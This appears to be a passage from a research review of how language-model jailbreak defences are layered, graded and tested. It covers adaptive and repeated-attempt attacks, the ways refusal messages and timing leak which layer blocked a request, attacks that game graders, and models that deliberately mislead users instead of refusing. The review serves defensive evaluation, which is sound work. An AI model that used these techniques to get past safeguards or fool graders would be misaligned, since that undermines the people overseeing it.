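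Putting layers in different places doesn't always block more attacks, however. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared combinations of 15 defences against five attacks, chosen from 19 for their success on undefended models. Four guards on the answer reduced attack success by 87.6% on average, and four on the request reduced it by 95.4%. Two on each side reduced it by 94.6%, but lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by only 7.8%, compared with 11.5% for the four request guards. None of the attacks targeted a particular defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these results suggest.

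### Order, shared models and training data

If every layer reads the same text and any one of them can block it, their order affects how much computation is needed but not what gets through. Order affects security when a layer rewrites the text, because the next layer then checks a different version. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only one order and warn that their results don't apply to others.

Layered defences can also be weaker when an early layer decides whether the later ones run, as it does in a cascade. Bayoumi and colleagues first designed their defence to apply only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the defence to every request.

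Layers built on related models may share mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models from the same family agree more in their errors. Shared errors are hard to notice because the layers' results do not conflict. Using a second layer from another company may not solve the problem. Yang added a judge from a third company, with reliable records of which model had answered, and found no clear advantage in pairing it with a Claude judge over pairing two Claude judges.

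Training safeguards on separate data does not guarantee that they fail independently. Apart from the two probes, the trained safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack shared no training data, yet their failures were correlated, mainly because some requests were easy for the attacker whatever the safeguard. The probe and the external classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* were trained on the same kind of data but complemented each other better than two external classifiers did. A layer's input and how it reaches a verdict seem to matter more than whether its training data is separate. No study here varied only the training data, so this is a reasonable guess from a few cases.

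### Telling the user which layer refused

A refusal that names the layer responsible can help an attacker get past several layers, because it shows which ones the prompt has already passed and lets the attacker concentrate on the one that remains. A generic refusal shows only that something in the prompt failed. Similarly, a combination lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 possible settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 30 tries. Layers are harder to solve separately than dials, since a change that satisfies one layer may alert another, but knowing which layer refused still makes the attacker's search easier.

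The timing of a refusal can reveal which layer blocked an attempt. An instant refusal suggests a check on the request, while an answer that stops halfway shows that the request got through and a later layer caught the text. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving all refusals the same format and timing, and keeping the models used as filters separate from publicly available ones. Uniform timing is hard to achieve when answers appear to users word by word.

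It is uncertain how much secrecy helps. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attack on 100 requests with the replies hidden, so the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed. The attack still got past the layered defence on Qwen for 41 of them, compared with 48 when the attacker could read the replies, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of its success came from trying again. But the visible replies never named the layer that had blocked the answer, so the experiment doesn't test that more damaging kind of leak.

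Vague refusals also leave honest users unsure whether to rephrase a question, apply for vetted access or report a mistake. Anthropic's API helps them by attaching a classifier category to a refusal, but attackers can see the category too.

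## How do testers decide that an attack has succeeded?

An attack success rate depends on which answers the grader counts as harmful. Programs do most of the grading, because a test can produce thousands of answers and only an expert can properly check one about virology or explosives. Two programs can give opposite verdicts on the same attack.

### Why a missing refusal is not a success

In early jailbreak studies, researchers often counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase, as Mu recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). This method takes few resources and is easy to reproduce, but a response without a refusal can still be vague, wrong or off topic.

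Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 answers merely translated the request back into English.

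A classifier trained on human preferences, the third grader, counted 62.7% of the translation attacks as successful. But it counted none of the attacks that used a fictional scenario, while the language model counted 37.3% of those. No grader was consistently stricter than the others, so readers can't convert one study's success rate into another's by scaling it down.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a grading error will be recorded as a successful attack. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes and the attacker gets 100 tries at each request, 63% of requests will show at least one false success. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without a jailbreak, checking for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while grading with a language model gave 50%.

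### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Two benchmarks from 2024 moved the field towards judging what an answer contains. In HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, testers use a classifier to check whether an answer is an example of a described forbidden behaviour. An answer that appears to attempt the behaviour counts as a successful attack, even if its content is wrong.

StrongREJECT, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, was a response to "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model complies but says nothing useful. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0). It then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is, each from 1 to 5:

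score = (1 − *r*) · (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which counts as a success at the 0.5 threshold Nguyen and colleagues used.

The StrongREJECT and HarmBench graders agree fairly well with human judgments. Mu compared six graders on 400 answers that people had labelled. StrongREJECT's method matched the human labels on 89.5% of answers, and HarmBench's classifier matched them on 88.3%. JADES, a newer grader that splits the request into weighted sub-questions, did best, at 92.3%.

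When real successes are rare, a high agreement rate can make a grader look better than it is. Mu's second test set had 330 answers, of which 73 were successes, so a grader that marked every answer as a failure would have agreed with the labels 78% of the time. The grader from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, reached 85.5% agreement, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

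Grader developers also tend to report better results than outsiders find. *JailMeter* (2026) introduced both that second test set and a grader that scored 97.27% on it. When Mu ran the graders with a shared judge model, JADES scored highest on that set, at 95.2%.

### Counting the dangerous points in an answer

A specific and convincing answer may still contain little that an attacker needs. Anthropic therefore compares each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. Sharma and colleagues describe the procedure, called rubric grading:

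1. A helpful-only model answers the harmful question five times.
2. A language model lists the key points of each answer, such as a particular temperature, duration or piece of equipment. It leaves out words from the question, so that an answer can't score by repeating it, and usually leaves out safety advice and common knowledge. Most answers yield between 8 and 18 points.
3. The language model merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping mainly the points that most of the answers share.
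4. The researchers work out how many of the rubric's points an unguarded answer contains on average, which is typically about two-thirds.
5. If the jailbroken answer is in code or otherwise disguised, a language model rewrites it in plain English. A grader then counts the points it contains.
6. The answer passes if its count reaches a set share of the unguarded average.

In the bug bounty for its early classifiers, Anthropic counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half as many rubric points as unguarded answers did on average. If a rubric had 12 points and unguarded answers contained 8 of them on average, an answer would need 4 points, or a third of the rubric. For automated tests, the threshold was a quarter of the average, with a minimum of two points. A language model also had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question.

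The method measures whether an answer contains the expected content, but not whether that content is correct. If the unguarded model makes the same mistake in most of its answers, that mistake becomes an item on the rubric.

Participants in the bug bounty also learned to exploit the grading. In the most successful reports, they mainly reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly beaten the grader, not the classifiers. When the researchers ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% of the answers passed, probably because the rewording had changed the question. A low success rate on such prompts is therefore partly due to poor prompts.

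### How the definition changes the verdict

Testers also have to decide how many questions an attack must get answered to count as universal. In its later red-teaming, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic used eight questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model's answers. It counted as a universal jailbreak only if it did so for all eight. Anthropic also paid a bonus for each "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the detail in the unguarded model's answer.

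FAR.AI uses more requests and a lower cut-off. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full account of FAR.AI's tests, defines an attack as universal if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). Half the requests are technical, with content that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half are plainly malicious.

An answer counts as a successful attack only if it passes three automated graders, all based on GPT-5.4-mini. One scores how fully the answer complies with the request and another scores how relevant it is, and both scores must be at least 0.75. The third checks that the answer contains at least half the harmful points on a rubric. This is stricter than requiring half as many points as unguarded answers contain on average, because unguarded answers don't contain every point.

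In an invented example, an attack is tried on eight questions. Each is graded on a 12-point rubric, and a model without safeguards averages 8 points on each. The attacked model refuses one question, and its other answers score 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The table assumes that both organisations use this rubric and that the answers satisfy FAR.AI's other two graders.

| Criterion | Points needed | Answers that pass | Verdict |
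|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | None | 7 of 8 | 87.5% success rate |
| Anthropic, high-risk vulnerability | 4 | 6 of 8 | Met |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreak | 4 | 6 of 8 | Not met |
| FAR.AI, universal jailbreak | 6 | 4 of 8 | Not met |

The same thing happened in Anthropic's earlier bug bounty, which used ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none contained answers to more than five with full detail.

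The result also depends on how many questions an attack must work on. An attack that works on 75% of the questions in a domain would work on at least six of eight randomly chosen questions 68% of the time, but on all eight only 10% of the time. So even if no attack met the all-eight standard, one may still work on most questions. A single hard question can also decide the result. In the ten-question bug bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail and only four answered the hardest.

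FAR.AI's larger set gives a steadier estimate, but running every attack on every request would take too many resources. FAR.AI therefore first tries each attack on eight requests per domain and drops any that succeeds on fewer than four, then screens the remaining attacks again with 24 more requests. An attack with a recorded success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so screening should eliminate few universal jailbreaks.

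### How often the graders are wrong

FAR.AI checked its three graders against human labels on 600 answers. Five members of its red team labelled the answers, and they counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the original goal. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the answers and mostly agreed.

The graders and the people disagreed on 84 answers. Reviewers labelled those again without seeing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the graders on 18. After this correction, Timm and colleagues report:

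| | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which graders and people agreed | 534 of 600 | 89.0% |
| Failed attacks that the graders passed | 8 of 354 | 2.3% |
| Successful attacks that the graders missed | 58 of 246 | 23.6% |

Agreement between the graders and the people was 86.0% before the correction. The correction could only raise that figure, because nobody reviewed the answers on which they already agreed.

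The missed attacks matter for the 75% cut-off. If the graders make errors at these rates on every attack, then

recorded rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

Graders would record an attack that succeeds on 80% of requests at about 62%, short of the required 75%. The attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to be recorded at 75%. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes, so they would record even an attack that always worked at about 67% on average.

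The real effect is probably smaller, because graders should recognise a detailed answer more easily than a borderline one. FAR.AI recorded universal biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3, which would have been unlikely if the graders missed a third of every attack's successes. Still, FAR.AI's counts are probably too low for attacks near the cut-off. Its failure to find an attack is also weaker evidence that none exists in biology than in cybersecurity, where the graders missed only 11.4% of successes.

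For the most robust models, graders can instead overcount successful attacks. The sample included 100 answers from GPT-5.5. Human reviewers judged that none was a jailbreak, but the graders counted two as successes. When real successes are that rare, most of the recorded successes can be false positives.

Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect comparisons between models. The graders missed successful attacks at similar rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which supports the claim for those two models. But the checked answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 included no successful attacks, so the check couldn't measure the graders' miss rate for them.

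### Answers that look right but are wrong

FAR.AI's labellers judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. A detailed answer can still contain a fatal mistake, which the model sometimes includes deliberately.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 154 answers in which models deliberately misled the user instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful attacks, with StrongREJECT's method counting the most. The paper's own grader, SEAV, counted 42.2%.

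SEAV splits an answer into steps and checks each one by web search. It then shuffles the steps, works out which must come before others, and compares the result with the original order. Finally, a language model scores how usable the whole procedure is. On ordinary answers with human labels, SEAV was about as accurate as StrongREJECT's method, so it isn't stricter about everything.

Other graders are particularly weak at checking the order of steps. Wu and colleagues took 137 harmless how-to guides and rearranged the steps so that the procedure no longer made sense. StrongREJECT's method changed its verdict on 1.5% of the guides it had passed in their original order, while SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0% of those it had passed.

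The researchers then applied SEAV to multi-step answers that four earlier benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% of the answers from three benchmarks and none from the fourth. Some published success rates may therefore be well above the rate of usable harmful answers. But no expert decided whether SEAV or the original labels were right, and each sample had fewer than 80 answers.

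SEAV can pass instructions that are correct but too vague to follow, such as "drill a hole" with no size or position. Grading 1,000 answers one after another also costs about $200 and takes about nine hours.

An attack can count as a success even when the model's answer is wrong. If a model tries to explain how to make a nerve agent and gets the chemistry wrong, the safeguards have still failed, and the next attempt may be right. For requests of this kind, Wu and colleagues suggest counting any answer other than a refusal as a failure. Developers should count wrong answers when testing whether the safeguards work, but not when estimating how much the attacker gained.

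### Loss of ability under attack

A jailbroken answer can also be wrong because the attack itself makes the model perform worse. Researchers usually measure this "jailbreak tax" by applying the jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers:

loss = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without attack

By this measure, Claude Opus 4 lost 34% and 56% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond under the two attacks that combined splitting and disguise.

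*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Llama models by up to 91%, with no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much accuracy was lost. Larger models lost as much as smaller ones, which suggested that this loss might give lasting protection.

Newer results contradict this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode a disguised question.

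Even the 7.7% figure may overstate the protection, because most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest automated attack in the set does get past them, and it lowered Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%.

Jailbreaks still reduced performance more on questions that require reasoning than on those that mostly require recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that needs little reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance on a longer agentic task by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to assume that a jailbroken model is less dangerous unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

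## Why do defences that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

Even a perfect grader can judge only the attacks that a tester tries. In a static test, the tester chooses those attacks in advance, often from a published collection. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each attempt based on how the particular defence responds. Many defences for language models have done very well in static tests but very badly against adaptive attacks, as defences for image classifiers did before them.

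### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

The assumption that the attacker knows how a defence works goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Under his rule, a designer keeps secret only something small, such as a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies this rule to machine learning. It accepts a secret if the developer can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every request meet both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the output with what the system should have produced. The inner workings of a safety classifier are a poor secret by this standard, since replacing them means retraining and attackers can learn a little about the threshold from every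 refusal.

Ordinary testing is also a poor guide to how a system will perform against someone who chooses their inputs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A test of a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random.

### What happened with image classifiers

By 2013, researchers knew that a classifier could mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice. The usual attack calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, adjusts the image accordingly, and repeats these steps many times. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless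 to an attacker, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. The three researchers used an approximate gradient or another workaround, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Under its designers' strongest attack, the classifier still got 32.8% of the images right. The designers had ruled out an attack that accounted for many more random patterns, calling it "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues' attack averaged over the randomness and reduced accuracy to 0%.

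Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then defeated all thirteen of the recent defences it examined, using techniques already in the literature. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they commonly reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking it for theirs. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' own and often targeted only the one or two components that mattered. Surviving "an adaptive attack" is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, unless somebody designed the attack for that defence.

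### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that language model researchers had forgotten this lesson. They said designers were testing defences against stored prompts, or with a generic search that used little computing power. The team tested twelve published defences with attacks chosen to suit each. The automated attacks all propose a prompt, score the defended system's response, keep the best attempts and use them to write the next ones. Gradient methods calculate promising changes from the model's internals, reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores, and search methods use a language model to rewrite earlier attempts. More than 500 people also attacked defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

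The table gives attack success rates. For fixed attacks, the protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except with MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Family | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | Not given | 98% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
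| Training on attacks | StruQ | Not given | 100% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit breakers | Not given | 100% |
| Filter models | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter models | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter models | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Filter models | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Not given | Over 80% |

Most designers originally reported rates near zero. Two of the defences, RPO and circuit breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection. The rates are not comparable across defences because Nasr and colleagues followed each designer's own test procedure. For Data Sentinel, for example, the figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of its own.

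Extra instructions added almost nothing. The same kinds of attack worked with and without them.

The result for circuit breakers, which train a model to break off harmful answers, relied on information that an ordinary customer can't usually see. The attacking model's score depended partly on the probabilities that the protected model gave to harmful text. *Revisiting JBShield* cites another team that reached 100% success against both released circuit-breaker models by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which no customer of a hosted model can do. Both results show that the protected models could still produce harmful text, but they are weaker evidence of how easily a customer could obtain it.

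Seeing each filter's confidence score also helped the attacker. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Three of the four filters are small classifiers, far simpler than the systems around Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so their failure doesn't show that those systems would fail as badly. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

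The MELON defence runs an AI agent a second time with a dummy request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. With Llama 3.3 as the protected model, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information. The difference is a direct estimate of how much secrecy helped.

On a different model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time even with no added defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly when tested on this model with the fixed attack.

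People did better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Many people tried each scenario, which gave them an advantage as a group, but the best individual who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

### The same gap on current models

Static tests also understate the weaknesses of recent hosted models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An automated search guided by the models' replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

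These rates have different denominators, because each request was tried with six fixed disguises. But even if every success had been on a different request, the fixed attacks would have worked on only 1.0% and 0.2% of requests. The search also had several tries at each request, though it usually succeeded within the first round or two. The requests covered ten broad categories, from misinformation to copyright, so the results are weak evidence about biological weapons, where Anthropic's safeguards are strictest.

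An attack can be nearly as strong without feedback from the target. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording without feedback succeeded on 7.6% of requests, compared with 8.8% for the search. On Fable 5, the same kind of rewording succeeded on only 0.4%, although Franco used a different attacking model for each target.

### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

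1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. Testers can easily miss a rate this low, because even 3,000 tries have a 5% chance of all failing.

Repeating a prompt works on a language model because the model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse the prompt once but answer it the next time. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so the attacker has to change the wording to get past it. Similar wordings tend to fail together, which means the formula can overstate the attacker's chances.

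Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have a 0.2% chance of success per try and the other half never work. The average is 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of requests, compared with 63% if every request had a 0.1% chance. In general, according to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially for any one request, but the average of that chance over many requests can shrink much more slowly.

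Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict long attacks from short ones. They make *n* tries at each request, estimate how much the requests differ, and calculate

success after *N* tries = 1 − (1 − success after *n* tries) · (*n* / *N*)ᵅ

The exponent α is small when many requests are very hard. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 70% will succeed within 1,000. Predictions of this kind missed the measured rate by less than two percentage points on average, compared with twelve for a simpler method. Extrapolating much further is riskier. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and uses a different distribution of difficulty, which could give different predictions for a million tries.

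The number of tries can change which attack looks strongest. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrote its prompts scored 32 percentage points higher than a fictional-scenario attack when the first could collect up to 25 answers and the second only one. With five answers each, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower. The researchers had also cut it from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

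### Measuring robustness by effort

Suppose one model gives harmful help on the first try and another on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries gives both a 100% attack success rate. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much computation an attack needs. They add up the arithmetic operations done by the protected model, the grader and any attacking model, and plot the attack success rate against the total. The idea comes from the "work factor" in computer security, the effort needed to break a system.

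The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to break half the requests. It compares the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting after each reply | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient search | Never reached half | 189.0 |

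The training made the first two attacks somewhat harder but made the model more vulnerable to the third. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, which were in natural language, whereas gradient search produces strings that nobody would write. The effort an attack required also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm on the safety-trained model, so a single overall figure can hide the kinds that are easiest to elicit.

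A model that takes more computation to attack isn't always more resistant. Gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run, which accounts for most of the increase. On a hosted model, the provider does much of the computing, and the attacker needs accounts, time and money for fees. The study used only small open models and at most ten queries, and none of its attacks targeted a particular defence.

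FAR.AI's dollar estimates, such as $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are closer to what a customer would face. But Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that search against the live target, so the $14,000 lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applies to someone who follows their method. They describe passing their test as a minimum standard, not proof of security.

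### Do bans and rate limits change the answer?

Tests with unlimited budgets leave out much of what stops real attackers. A provider can ban accounts, limit how fast they send requests and charge for each request. Suppose an attack succeeds on 0.1% of attempts and the provider bans an account after ten flagged attempts. One account then has about a 1% chance of success, and 1,000 attempts require 100 accounts. If each account needs a separate identity check, many attackers will give up.

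In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated search that found universal jailbreaks against the strongest deployed classifiers. However, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the search triggered many flags, a pattern that monitoring across requests could catch.

Limits on accounts do little against an attack that needs few tries. Successful attacks found by Nasr and colleagues' search took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. An attacker can also practise on an open-weight model, where nobody can ban them, and send only the finished prompts to the hosted one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by optimising attacks on a very small model and trying them on a larger one. The attacks worked on 15% of requests, and further optimisation stopped helping, so practising on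 another model is useful but does not fully replace access to the target.

Cost also deters attackers less when they can share the result. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it before the developer notices, it costs them $14 each. Athalye and colleagues go further and reject artificial limits on an attacker's computation, arguing that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right for such small differences, but less convincing when an attack needs a hundred accounts instead of one.

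The practical limits are a good reason to discount slow attacks that set off many flags, but they don't justify trusting a defence that breaks within fifty queries. A developer who relies on bans should leave them on during some of the testing and report how many accounts the testers lost.

### What a credible evaluation includes

A credible evaluation starts with a claim that a test could disprove, such as "Attackers who know the design and have 20 accounts and $10,000 will get usable answers to fewer than 5% of these requests." The claim "resistant to jailbreaks" is too vague for this.

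Testers should design their attacks after the developer has finished the defence, and design new ones whenever the defence changes. They need to know how the defence works and attack the complete system with several methods, including manual attacks by skilled people. A request should count as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack works on the first 30 of 100 requests and another works on the next 30, each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who uses both succeeds on 60%.

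When an attack fails, testers have to check that the attack was sound. It should work on the same model without the defence. An attacker with access to the model's internals should also do at least as well as one without it. If the attacker with access does worse, Athalye and colleagues treat that as a sign that its attack is faulty. Even a thorough evaluation can't prove that a defence is secure, so the results should include how hard the testers tried to break it.

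Testers should allow the same budget against every defence they compare, and report success rates for several numbers of tries, along with their cost. They should also report how many harmless requests the defence blocked, or how many ordinary tasks the system could still complete. People should check the successes by hand, because an attacking model can exploit the scoring. GPT-Red did this, and so did the attacking model in one test by Nasr and colleagues, which did so by repeating a string many times.

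## What have red-teamers and independent testers found?

Developers pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, and government institutes and nonprofits run their own tests. The best-protected models have become much harder to break, though how much harder depends on who is attacking. Several published comparisons are based on very few successful attacks.

### How a paid red-teaming programme works

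Anthropic ran its first large red-teaming programme on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. They included university professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

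Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had to find one method of getting the model to answer all ten. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, participants could also submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more, whereas a real attacker without scientific training would not get that feedback.

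Anthropic used its usage logs to estimate how many hours participants worked. It divided time into equal blocks and counted every block in which a participant used the system. With five-minute blocks, queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:12 count as ten minutes. This leaves out time spent thinking or working offline, so Anthropic adjusted the estimate using participants' own reports of how long they had worked. It paid $50 per reply, regardless of the number of hours. The adjusted estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000". The estimate could still be too high, because people may overstate their hours.

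Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. That is low pay for a security professional, so the programme may have attracted less effort from experts than the top reward suggests.

### The first round and the public demonstration

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues also combined each participant's reports, since an attacker can use several methods. No participant's combined reports contained fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

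The prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it was too strict for a real product, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

The researchers reran a tenth of the participants' prompts on versions of the model with fewer safeguards to measure how much each layer contributed. About 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But participants had written these prompts to get past both classifiers, so the 14% doesn't measure how well they would have done against refusal training alone.

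In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration in which anyone could try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four people got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first round had involved similar effort but produced no universal jailbreak. The questions, the participants and the strictness of the classifiers had all changed between rounds, so it is unclear which change mattered most. But the demonstration showed that a few thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

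### Four systems and 21 serious weaknesses

Anthropic later ran paid red-teaming programmes against four successive designs, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the results. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got at least six of the eight questions answered at half detail.

| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
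|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The query count excludes participants whom the classifiers refused less than 5% of the time, because some people had probably joined to use the model for free. Without this filter, ordinary chats would have made every system look more secure.

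Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack achieved the same result against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Nobody in the programme achieved it against the production system, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

Testers made 198,000 attempts in those 1,736 hours, about one every half-minute. People can't design a new attack that fast, so many were probably small variations or came from scripts. The number of attempts is a useful measure of how persistent the testers were, but it greatly overstates how many different ideas they tried.

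### What such small counts can establish

The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half between the first system and the second, and by almost three-quarters between the first and the last. These drops are large, but they could fairly easily be due to chance.

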